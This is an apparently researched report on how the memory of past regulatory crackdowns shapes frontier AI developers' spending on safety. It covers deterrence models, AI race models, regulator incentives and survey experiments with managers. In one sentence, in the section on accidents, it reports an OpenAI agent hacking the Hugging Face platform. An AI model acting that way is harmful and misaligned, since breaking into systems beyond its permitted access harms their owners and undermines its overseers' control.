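# How memory of past regulatory crackdowns changes AI firms' investment in safety

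## What counts as a crackdown, a memory of one and an investment in safety

Governments rarely enforce the law against companies at an even pace. Years of light supervision can give way to a ban, a very large fine or a wave of investigations across an industry. The companies involved and their competitors then draw conclusions about what might happen next. Scholars have studied those conclusions for decades in fields such as pollution control and medicine. Apart from what a few new laws require, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, decide for themselves how much to spend on finding and reducing the harm their models can do. It is unclear whether the memory of a crackdown raises or lowers that spending.

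A developer that has lost a product to a government order, or watched a competitor lose one, may expect such orders to be expensive and spend more on safety to avoid them. It may also race to sell as much as possible before the next intervention, leave a market, spend the money on lobbying, or avoid learning things about its models that would look bad in court. Some of these reactions are familiar from other fields. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a review of research on technology regulation, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) report that firms facing unclear rules tend to delay investment, and that some take a larger part in policymaking or keep their plans flexible. The review covers innovation in general, so it doesn't show whether safety work also suffers.

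A chilling effect occurs when people or firms give up lawful and useful conduct because they fear a penalty. Opacity, probably the most worrying reaction for safety, means not testing for, recording or disclosing risks that outsiders would want to know about. Regulators try to counter it by encouraging self-reporting, in which a firm discloses its own violation or incident to the regulator before the regulator finds it. They may also offer a safe harbor, which is a legal promise of no penalty, or a smaller one, for those who meet stated conditions.

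### Crackdowns and steady enforcement

Criminologists have studied crackdowns longer than researchers of corporate regulation have. Scott (2004), in *The Benefits and Consequences of Police Crackdowns*, noted that journalists apply the word to almost any new police initiative, but reserved it for sudden and dramatic increases in police presence, sanctions and threats of arrest. In business, a crackdown is a sudden, visible rise in enforcement against a firm or an industry. A new statute does not count, nor does a strict annual inspection. A single large fine can count if nothing like it came before, though the line is blurry.

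Suddenness matters because much of a crackdown's effect comes from changing what people believe. *Using Crackdowns Constructively* reports the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's view that crackdowns are a kind of bluff, which leads potential offenders to think that the police are present more widely than they are. Some deterrence may remain after a crackdown ends, which researchers call residual deterrence. The same work cites a lasting fall in vehicle accidents after a campaign against drunk driving, but also cases where crime moved elsewhere or fell and then rose sharply.

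A regulator has a harder time bluffing a frontier developer, which employs lawyers to find out what the regulator can do. When the European Union was about to gain enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, Stan (2026) could report the exact size of the EU's evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The EU's conduct since then is a fair example of steady enforcement. The powers took effect on August 2, 2026, after a grace period and a public announcement. On August 24 the AI Office, the body that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Anyone who had read the law could have expected this timing. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, written by Mätzler as a representative of such providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

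Steady enforcement may influence firms more than sudden shocks do. For *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers of electroplating and chemical plants about what drove their environmental decisions, and found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than individual penalties. The finding relies on managers' own accounts of their motives, and it comes from a field, American environmental law, that already had decades of inspections. AI law has no such history, so developers have little steady enforcement to remember.

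### What companies do not know

Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what the rules will be, what conduct satisfies them, or when and against whom the government will enforce them. Studies often treat these as one kind of uncertainty, although each should affect safety spending quite differently.

In the United States, a developer planning a long testing program cannot tell which rules will apply to it. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), each state's law lets developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bill that would instead bar states for three years from making or enforcing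 laws that target the development of AI models.

A company can also know the rule without knowing what satisfies it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed the required level of detail among the choices California had to make.

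It is not even clear which companies SB 53 covers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, observed that a company such as Airbnb might technically qualify if it adapted another developer's large open model for customer service. He expected that, without official guidance, the question would be settled only after years of lawsuits and conflicting rulings.

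In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it did so through a secret letter issued without warning.

Uncertainty about when inspections will happen can help a regulator. A company that knows what safe conduct looks like, but not when it will be inspected, has a reason to be ready all the time, and formal models of deterrence use this effect. Uncertainty about what satisfies a rule is harder to defend, because no amount of testing can assure a company that it complies, and copying competitors may look like the safest course. Curl makes a related point about a California chatbot law that requires "reasonable measures" to protect minors. Courts often judge what is reasonable by what the industry already does, so companies have less incentive to do better.

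Uncertainty about future rules gives firms a reason to delay investment. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen explain that delay can be rational when a firm cannot reverse an investment and cannot predict the conditions it will face. Their argument applies less to much safety work than to building a factory, because a company can reassign a team of testers within weeks. Uncertainty therefore probably delays spending on safety staff less than it delays large capital projects, though nobody seems to have measured this.

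### Who remembers, and for how long

Enforcement memory is the effect of past enforcement on what a firm now expects and does. Researchers distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the later conduct of the firm that paid it, from general deterrence, the effect on other firms that saw it.

Specific deterrence has at least two parts. Earnhart and Friesen (2012) separate a manager's revised estimate of how likely and how large the next penalty will be from the experience of being penalized. The distinction matters for AI because a developer might be convinced that a crackdown was a one-time event and still behave differently because it was so unpleasant. Since real beliefs are hard to measure, Earnhart and Friesen gave a hypothetical choice to environmental managers at facilities subject to the US Clean Water Act.

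*General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) reports a telephone survey of officials at 233 facilities about penalties against other companies. The facilities were in the same industries as eight cases, chosen for the survey, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicized serious penalties in 2000. Of the officials, 89% could recall at least one fine against another company, but only 42% recognized the chosen case from their own industry. The median respondent remembered eight fines nationwide over the previous year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Most of those who guessed the size of the fine in the chosen case put it at about a tenth of the actual amount.

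Even so, 63% reported that they had at some point acted on news of another firm's penalty. The most common response was to review existing programs (57%), while 32% had put in new equipment. Yet managers who thought detection and fines more likely were not significantly more likely to have acted. Thornton and colleagues concluded that, for most firms, news of a penalty serves as a reminder to check their own routines and as reassurance that cheats get caught. They also warned that a survey taken at one moment cannot establish cause, and that publicized penalties may have more effect in the early years of a regulatory program. AI regulation is in its early years, and it covers very few companies, which surely follow each other's legal troubles more closely than electroplaters do.

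A company can keep such a memory in written procedures as well as in managers' beliefs. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, notes that documents last and are easy to share but capture complex lessons poorly, and that staff may keep following a protocol after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. He expects the risk of forgetting to be greatest when a lesson comes from outside the organization and must then pass between units that seldom talk. Lessons from regulators often take this route, since they arrive in the legal department but matter most to engineers. Broekema's article is conceptual and does not test these claims.

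Investors also remember crackdowns, regardless of who still works at the company. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen say that unpredictable enforcement raises the cost of financing. A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its main risks in writing. Anthropic took on this duty with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Memory inside a company can fade quickly. AIChE's *How to Communicate Accidents* summarizes a study in which Barry Throness interviewed employees about incidents from his own company's safety database. After three years, almost nobody remembered an incident except the people directly involved in it or responsible for the corrective work, despite written communication and redesigned training. The study covers only one company, and accidents rather than penalties, but it suggests that the memory of a crackdown may depend on a few people who can resign.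 Reorganization makes the loss worse, according to RSSB's *Corporate memory matters*, which draws on British rail accidents.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time a company spends finding and reducing the harm its product can do. For AI, it has four parts.

- Research looks for better ways to understand and control models.
- Testing before release includes checks for dangerous capabilities, trials of whether people do better at a harmful task with the model's help, and examination by outsiders.
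- Safeguards in the product include filters, monitoring for misuse and defenses against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its protections.
- Disclosure means telling outsiders about test results, incidents and how the company intends its models to behave.

A crackdown need not move all four kinds of investment in the same direction. Regulators can see disclosure directly and try out safeguards themselves, but they see little of the research, and its benefits come late. Testing is awkward for a nervous company because it produces records of risk that an opponent may later obtain.

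Compliance paperwork is not one of the four, and it can grow while they shrink. Often the same people write the documents and run the tests, and a regulator with few technical staff can more easily confirm that a document exists than that a safeguard works. Critics see this weakness in SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law makes companies disclose their intentions, when catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capability. ARI grants that SB 53 legally binds companies to their published commitments, which gives the paperwork some force but also gives their lawyers a reason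 to promise less.

A similar pattern appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. As American and European compliance deadlines approached, five of the companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The index judges that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, some of them citing competitors. This is evidence about what the companies promised, and it does not show that spending on safety fell or that enforcement influenced the changes to their pledges.

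Spending figures are rarely comparable enough to show how much companies invest in safety, because companies have no shared definition of safety work. An engineer who stops a model from inventing medical advice, for example, improves both the product and its safety. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen caution that research and development budgets may reflect compliance costs, so a rise after a crackdown could be largely spending on lawyers and paperwork. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems, which makes it harder to estimate what share of a company's effort goes to safety.

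One workaround is to count publications, as *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) does. Its author introduced a reposted version of the essay as an accurate measurement of something only dubiously connected to what one wants to know.

### The accident behind the crackdown

A company that doubles its testing staff in the year after a crackdown may be responding only to an earlier accident, because crackdowns usually follow accidents, and accidents change behavior by themselves. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory of how accidents change behavior from NASA's Challenger and Columbia disasters. They tested it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. A serious error pushed firms toward safety and away from goals such as efficiency and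 innovation. Over time this effect weakened, firms returned to their other goals, and new errors followed.

That rise and decline is also what enforcement memory would look like. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, an account of the same research, explains that pressure from the public, customers and regulators arrives together after a failure and eases as attention moves on. An outside observer would therefore struggle to tell the two apart.

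One such case has already occurred in AI. Stan reports that the EU's new powers were due to begin days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law had set that date long before, so the accident did not cause the enforcement. But if OpenAI had tightened its testing that August, the timing alone could not have shown whether the accident, the new powers or worried customers were responsible.

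Regulators tend to act against firms after an unusually bad year, and the next year is often more ordinary even without a fine. This makes it hard to tell whether a crackdown caused an improvement. Reported incidents may also fall because a company has become safer or because it has stopped looking for incidents.

Better evidence comes from comparisons that hold the accident constant: firms that heard the same bad news but faced different regulators, inspections done on a fixed schedule rather than in response to a scandal, or experiments in which the researcher decides who pays a penalty. Hardly any such comparisons exist in AI because there are so few frontier developers and so few enforcement actions against them, so most of the usable evidence has to come from other industries.

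## What economic models predict

Most economic models of deterrence build on Gary Becker's 1968 argument that a person considering an offense compares the gain from it with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. This implies that a company benefits from spending more on safety as long as each extra dollar lowers the expected penalty by more than a dollar.

Suppose a developer thinks that each year there is a 1 in 20 chance of a government action that would cost it $200 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. A testing program that removes the risk entirely but costs $12 million a year would cost more than it saves, so a developer that cares only about profit would not fund it.

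Becker's formula takes the chance of a penalty as given, but a developer has to estimate it and has little to go on besides past enforcement. The formula also treats a 1 in 20 chance of losing $200 million the same as a 1 in 2 chance of losing $20 million. Memory makes the two different, because a company can forget about penalties during the long gaps between rare ones.

### How one crackdown changes the estimate

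One simple way to model enforcement memory is to count the years with and without an enforcement action. The developer starts with the belief it would hold after seeing one year with an action and 19 without, which is a 5% chance of an action each year. A crackdown adds one year with an action, so the estimated chance rises to 2 in 21, or 9.5%. The expected loss rises to $19 million, so the $12 million testing program now pays for itself.

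How long a developer keeps paying for safety after a crackdown depends on how quickly it forgets the crackdown. A developer that weights every year equally has counts of (2, 29) after ten quiet years. One that gives older years less weight might multiply its old counts by 0.8 each year before adding the new year, which halves the weight of an event in about three years.

| Moment | No forgetting | Old counts shrink by a fifth each year |
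|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | 5% ($10 million) | 5% ($10 million) |
| Just after it | 9.5% ($19 million) | 9.5% ($19 million) |
| After five quiet years | 7.7% ($15 million) | 6.4% ($13 million) |
| After ten quiet years | 6.5% ($13 million) | 3.2% ($6 million) |
| After a second crackdown in year 11 | 9.4% ($19 million) | 18% ($37 million) |

The forgetful developer would cancel its testing program after the sixth quiet year. After ten, it is less worried than before the crackdown, because it has forgotten its original reasons for worrying as well as the crackdown. The crackdown still has an effect, since without it the same ten quiet years would have lowered the developer's estimate from 5% to 1.6%. The forgetful developer also reacts far more strongly to the second crackdown. Forgetting therefore makes safety spending swing up and down, rather than just making the company careless.

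The strength of the starting belief also matters. Counts of (0.1, 1.9) also give a 5% chance, but they describe a developer with almost no history to go on, so a single crackdown would raise its estimate to 37%. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, quote a similar point from a 1981 study of price fixing by Block, Nold and Sidak, who expected colluding firms' estimate of being caught to rise dramatically if it started out vague and low. AI developers are probably closer to this case than electroplaters are.

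All of this assumes that safety testing lowers the chance of a penalty. Suppose the developer concludes from the crackdown that the government acts more or less at random, so that testing would remove only a third of the risk. Even when the developer's fear is greatest, the testing program is then worth about $6 million a year, half its cost. Testing would not reduce the other $13 million of expected loss, but the developer would still have reason to lobby, hold cash or leave the market because of it. A crackdown without a stated reason, such as an order in a secret letter, seems especially likely to have this effect.

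### Why deterrence can outlast a crackdown

In practice, a regulator decides whether to keep inspecting, and companies can reason about that decision. The counts treat enforcement as an external event, but Dilmé and Garrett built a model that includes both the regulator's decision and the companies' reasoning about it.

In each period of the model, a new firm decides whether to break a rule, while a long-lived regulator decides whether to inspect. The regulator gains from a conviction, but it pays for each inspection and pays a start-up cost whenever it begins inspecting after a pause. The paper's example of start-up costs is the US Federal Trade Commission's crackdown on privacy offenses in the late 2000s, for which the agency needed a new forensics laboratory, new experts and new equipment. Firms can see past convictions but not inspections.

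If a regulator can start inspecting at no cost, past convictions don't affect what firms do. If there is a start-up cost, firms infer from a conviction that the regulator has already paid it and is probably still inspecting, so fewer of them break the rule. This effect is called residual deterrence. As time passes without a conviction, firms think it less and less likely that anyone is inspecting, and offending rises to its old level. Sherman called this deterrence decay in his work on police crackdowns.

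Firms' belief that the regulator is inspecting fades faster when more firms are breaking the rule. After each quiet period, firms multiply the odds that the regulator is inspecting by the share of firms that obey. If they start out 60% sure and 10% of firms offend, one quiet period lowers their estimate to 57%. If 40% offend, it falls to 47%, because an active inspector would have been more likely to catch someone. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that inspections have stopped when most firms obey, and a developer that relaxes after two quiet years may be overestimating how much those years show.

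Start-up costs have a price, however. In the periods when firms do not fear an inspection, the share that offends is

(1 − δ)(i + S) / (y − δS),

where y is the value of a conviction to the regulator, S is the start-up cost, (1 − δ)i is the cost of one inspection, and δ is the weight that the regulator gives to the next period compared with this one. With y = 10, i = 10 and δ = 0.9, the share is 10% when starting up is free and 27% when it costs 5. A higher start-up cost also lengthens residual deterrence, but when inspections are frequent enough, its overall effect is more offending. A long memory of the last crackdown may thus be a sign of a regulator that rarely manages to start one.

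Firms might instead overreact to recent news. Dilmé and Garrett cite a study of the British army in the First World War, in which executions for desertion modestly reduced desertion among English soldiers, even though a deserter was no more likely to be executed after a recent case. They suggest that convictions can help separate the two explanations. If firms merely overreact, convictions should become rarer right after a crackdown, whereas in Dilmé and Garrett's model they may become rarer or more common.

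The model implies that a developer should consider what enforcement capacity a regulator has built. An agency that has already hired model evaluators can continue enforcing at low cost, so a developer has good reason to expect more enforcement. An order that took one official and one letter does little to reduce the cost of the next, so it gives less reason to expect another. Dilmé and Garrett mostly assume that the regulator wants convictions. If it cares only about preventing offenses, there can be an equilibrium in which it never inspects, because a conviction would not change what firms expect.

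### Vague standards

In a 1986 article, Richard Craswell and John Calfee analyzed how companies respond when they do not know how much care the law requires. Under a vague standard, extra care lowers the chance that a court finds fault, so a company may take more care than the law requires. But courts may also clear a careless company or find a careful one at fault, which weakens the incentive to take care. Companies can therefore take too much care when the standard is moderately vague and too little when it is very vague.

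In a simple example, the penalty is $100 million and the right amount of care costs $50 million. Each cell gives the chance of a penalty, then the total expected cost, including the cost of care.

| Spending on care | Clear standard | Moderately vague | Very vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 100%, $120 million | 99%, $119 million | 65%, $85 million |
| $50 million | 0%, $50 million | 50%, $100 million | 50%, $100 million |
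| $70 million | 0%, $70 million | 5%, $75 million | 40%, $110 million |

Under the clear standard, the company spends exactly $50 million. Under the moderately vague standard, another $20 million of safety spending reduces the expected penalty by $45 million, so the company spends $70 million. Under the very vague standard, the same $20 million reduces the expected penalty by only $10 million, and the company does best by spending as little as it can.

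The memory of a crackdown can reverse this last result. If the company comes to expect a penalty of $250 million, the three totals in the last column become about $183 million, $175 million and $170 million, and the company switches from the least care to the most. Fear of a larger penalty can therefore make up for vague rules, though it may lead to too much care. A regulator can instead move other companies toward the first column, without making them more afraid, by explaining what a penalized company did wrong.

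"Too much" care here means more care than the standard was meant to require. It is unclear whether any current standard is high enough for catastrophic risks from AI, so some extra care might be welcome. But firms would still spend the extra money on whatever a court is likely to notice.

### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* gives the standard account of why unpredictable rules delay investments a company cannot undo. A company that invests today gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and that chance has value.

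In a simple example, a developer can build a specialized testing facility for $100 million now or wait until next year, when the government will decide which tests to require. Depending on that decision, the facility is equally likely to turn out to be worth $180 million or $40 million. Building now gives an average gain of $10 million. Waiting and building only after a favorable decision gives a gain of $80 million half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $40 million, so waiting is better even though building now would be profitable on average.

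The result depends on the developer losing its money if it doesn't need the facility. If the developer could sell an unneeded facility for the full $100 million, it would also gain $40 million on average by building now, plus an extra year of use.

Most safety work is closer to this second case, since testers can move to other projects and knowledge of how a model fails is useful under almost any rule. The exceptions are tools built for one regulator's required format and disclosure. A company cannot take back a published finding that its model helps with a dangerous task, so a company that is unsure how regulators will treat such findings has a reason to wait before publishing, and perhaps before testing.

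Releasing a model can be much harder to undo than testing it, especially if anyone can download it, so here the value of waiting favors safety. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) reviews two papers that reach different conclusions about whether to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that uncertainty about disasters that resolves over time is a reason to adopt AI more slowly. Gans concludes that faster adoption may be justified as long as it can be reversed, because people learn about harm through use.

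Guerreiro and colleagues model testing as a way for developers to learn about a product before releasing it widely. A developer who is unsure about a product releases it to a small group first, accepting some short-term loss, and uses the results to decide whether to release it to everyone. Developers would do some of this testing even without regulation. However, the model assumes that they are more optimistic than the rest of society about harm to others. Under that assumption, making them pay afterward for the actual damage does not produce the right amount of testing. The regulator does better by deciding whether a product needs a test and how large the test should be, then approving or withdrawing the product based on the results.

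Any policy that relies on the memory of penalties has trouble deterring a developer that is sure its model is harmless, because the developer thinks even a huge penalty is very unlikely to be imposed on it. Competition further weakens the case for waiting, since a developer that delays a release to learn more may lose the market to another company.

### Racing

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a race to build transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model, in which each firm has a level of capability (how fast it could develop the technology without precautions) and precautions slow it down. The fastest firm wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

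Suppose two firms with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 know each other's strength and care only about winning. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its speed would be 0.2, and its rival could win with a safety level of 0.25 and a speed of 0.25. To be sure of winning, the leader must cut its safety to 0.2, which makes it as fast as a rival that takes no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If each firm instead values a safe win by the other half as much as its own, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win, because the rival would gain nothing by cutting its own safety enough to beat it.

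In this model, a crackdown that slows the leader without requiring precautions makes the race more dangerous. In the more hostile race, a crackdown that reduced the leader's capability from 0.7 to 0.6 would lead it to cut its safety from 0.2 to 0.1. A crackdown that slowed only the weaker firm would make the race safer.

Armstrong and his coauthors also found that the danger grows when firms know more about each other's capabilities, but this result depends on the race being a single contest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research gradually catches up. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. Evenly matched firms may both pause while they are only slightly ahead of safety, and race once they are far ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed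 of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarizes the results, reports that firms can keep racing permanently only if the risk is low, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back together. Penalties may therefore make a mutual slowdown harder if they lead companies to hide what their models can do.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms and the size of their budgets affect the way each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe once one of them succeeds. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt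 a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The effect of extra money depends on the same critical number of firms. More money always speeds up development, but in a market with few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because firms spend part of it on precautions. By the same logic, a large fine in a concentrated market could reduce safety by shrinking the budget for precautions. The fine's deterrent effect would increase safety, and the comparison doesn't show which effect is larger. There are few developers at the frontier, but nobody knows whether there are fewer than the critical number.

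Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can get its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to caution, which may explain why companies ask for rules that bind everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is the best choice no matter what the other side does, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

The most plausible reason drug companies resist the temptation to race untested products to market, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in established industries pay for their own safety failures. Another group of models suggests that such penalties may need to be quite likely before they stop a race.

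### How likely a penalty must be to stop a race

*To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a model in which safe firms pay a cost and advance at normal speed, while unsafe firms avoid the cost and advance faster. If an unsafe firm wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The disaster hurts only that firm, unlike in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Firms copy whichever strategy has been more successful, so the model does not require them to be fully rational.

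*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) analyses a short race for a large prize, in which unsafe firms move s times as fast as safe ones. Firms collectively do better with safety if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but safety spreads by itself only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). When unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, firms race although they would be better off if all of them were careful. Below 33%, risk-taking is better for the group, and punishing it does harm. Because regulators can rarely measure the risk in advance, Han and colleagues prefer voluntary safety commitments, with sanctions only for firms that break them.

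*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds regulators that can catch unsafe firms and slow them down to a model of an AI race. In a simplified version, suppose that unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, that the risk of disaster is 50%, and that a regulator stops any unsafe firm it catches, leaving the prize to the rival. Safety then spreads only if the chance of being caught during the race is above one in three.

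The developer from the first example put the yearly chance of a penalty at 5% before the crackdown and 9.5% after it. Over a two-year race, the total chance rises from about 10% to 18%, which is not enough to stop the developer from racing. Over a five-year race, it rises from about 23% to 39%, and the memory of the crackdown changes the developer's behavior. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern probably does not, because a developer that expects the race to end soon has little reason to care about a penalty that may come later.

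### Regulators with a record

A firm can also react to how hard a regulator seems to be working. In Bova and colleagues' model, some firms develop safely only if they see that their regulator has invested in good detection methods. This makes it dangerous to pay private regulators only for the violations they catch, because a good regulator deters violations and is left with none to catch, so it can no longer cover its costs. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators routinely and withholding payment when they miss something they should have found.

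*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds the public to the model. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce. A developer gains from safety when its extra cost is less than the punishment multiplied by both the share of users who trust AI and the share of regulators who enforce. In one example, the punishment is 1.5 and the extra cost is 0.5, so the product of the two shares must exceed one third.

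In the basic version of the model, enforcement never lasts, because it is costly and regulators receive the same funding whether they enforce or not. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can produce a cycle. When products are unsafe, regulators profit from enforcement, so developers become careful. Regulators then have nothing to gain from enforcing, and unsafe products return. To an outsider this would look like a series of crackdowns followed by forgetting, although the cycle in the model comes from changing incentives and involves no forgetting.

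The cycle can end if users know each regulator's record and refuse to use AI overseen by regulators with poor records. Regulators then lose their funding when they stop enforcing. With a cost of regulation of 0.5, against funding of 4, this leads to lasting enforcement and safe products, but with a cost of 5 it does not, and trust either never develops or repeatedly rises and falls. The high-cost case may be more relevant to frontier AI, where evaluation requires expensive computing power and scarce experts. Ordinary users also seem unlikely to follow a regulator's record, though large business customers might.

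### Companies that build on each other's models

For many AI products, a general developer trains the model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest case, the developer moves first and brings the AI model to some level of safety, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The specialist then raises the level further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. Revenue equals the final safety level, and here the two companies split it equally.

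1. With no rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.
2. The government now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. Both companies already exceed this, so the rule looks harmless.
3. The developer realizes that it can do nothing. The specialist will still have to reach 0.4, at a cost of 0.16, and will accept this because its share of revenue is 0.2.
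4. The developer earns 0.2 without spending anything, which beats 0.1875. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the specialist's profit falls to 0.04.

A floor of 0.3 would change nothing, because the developer would earn only 0.15 by doing no safety work. The dangerous floors are those between 0.375 and 0.5, just below what the companies would have done anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such floor exists for any revenue split that gives each company a share.

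Rules for both companies can avoid the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it would with no rule. Each would have liked to promise this effort but could not trust the other to deliver. A crackdown that set a modest standard for companies that use AI but no duties for upstream developers would fit the case in which regulation backfires fairly well.

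The result depends on how the market works. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing companies, and finds that minimum standards do not backfire in that market. Accidents raise a company's costs in the model, so a safer company can take business from its rivals, and competition generally leads the companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer may still invest too little, because its customers do not fully pay it for the benefits of its safety work.

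Fines for accidents also raise safety investment in Tsoy's model, with diminishing returns. If doubling the safety data halves the errors that training can remove, and customers still do some safety work of their own, doubling the cost of those errors raises total investment by about 41%. The fines also reduce profits, and very strict rules may drive companies away from AI. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers only everyday errors, such as toxic answers or bad advice, not catastrophes.

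### Which assumptions produce caution and which produce racing

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what safety does for the company that pays for it.

| Assumption | More caution | More racing or neglect |
|---|---|---|
| How care affects penalties | Care clearly lowers the chance of a penalty | Penalties seem random, or the standard is very vague |
| How safety affects sales | Fewer accidents win customers | Precautions delay a product, and the first to finish takes most of the market |
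| Who suffers from a disaster | Mostly the careless firm, with high probability | Everyone, including firms that stayed out of the race |
| The state of competition | Few firms and a clear leader | Many firms, or closely matched ones |
| When the penalty comes | Before the race is decided | After the winner has taken the prize |

A frontier AI developer faces some safety problems that its customers can see and others that they can't. Customers notice when a model gives bad legal advice, so a company that fixes the problem can expect more business. They can't tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and the harm would fall mostly on people who aren't customers. Economic models therefore suggest that the memory of a crackdown should increase spending on everyday safety fairly reliably, but should increase spending on catastrophic risks much less unless the crackdown was about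 those risks and came with a clear standard.

That prediction combines models that economists built separately. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, firms learn from past convictions but do not compete with each other. Firms in Laufer's and Tsoy's models depend on each other but always obey the rules, so they have no enforcement to remember.

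## What experiments with people and simulated firms show

Experiments are good at showing cause and effect because researchers randomly assign who hears about a rule or pays a penalty. We learn much less from them about what a board would do with billions of dollars at stake, because nobody can impose a crackdown on randomly chosen frontier developers.

### Managers who read about regulation

For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,245 managers in August 2019. The managers worked in health care, retail and wholesale, or transportation, at US businesses with at least 50 employees. The survey took them about seven minutes on average.

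Everyone first read that early adopters of AI were seeing benefits. The control group then read that executives would need to think about strategy, transparency, bias, safety and privacy. The other four groups instead read about one kind of regulation:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed federal law under which companies would disclose how they built their AI systems and how the systems affect safety, fairness and privacy;
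- the approach of the regulator for the manager's own industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care;
- existing laws that already apply to AI, including those on negligence and employment discrimination;
- the California Consumer Privacy Act, which was about to take effect.

The managers then estimated how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year (3.4 on average) and divided an AI budget among six purposes. The table shows how each group differed from the control group. The budget columns are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

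| What the group read about | Processes using AI | Strategy | Hiring | Staff training | Outside software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | −0.55* | +3.0* | +2.2 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Industry regulator | −0.39 | +2.2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Existing laws | −0.62* | +2.7 | −0.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| California privacy law | −0.44* | +0.4 | +0.9 | −1.7 | −1.1 |

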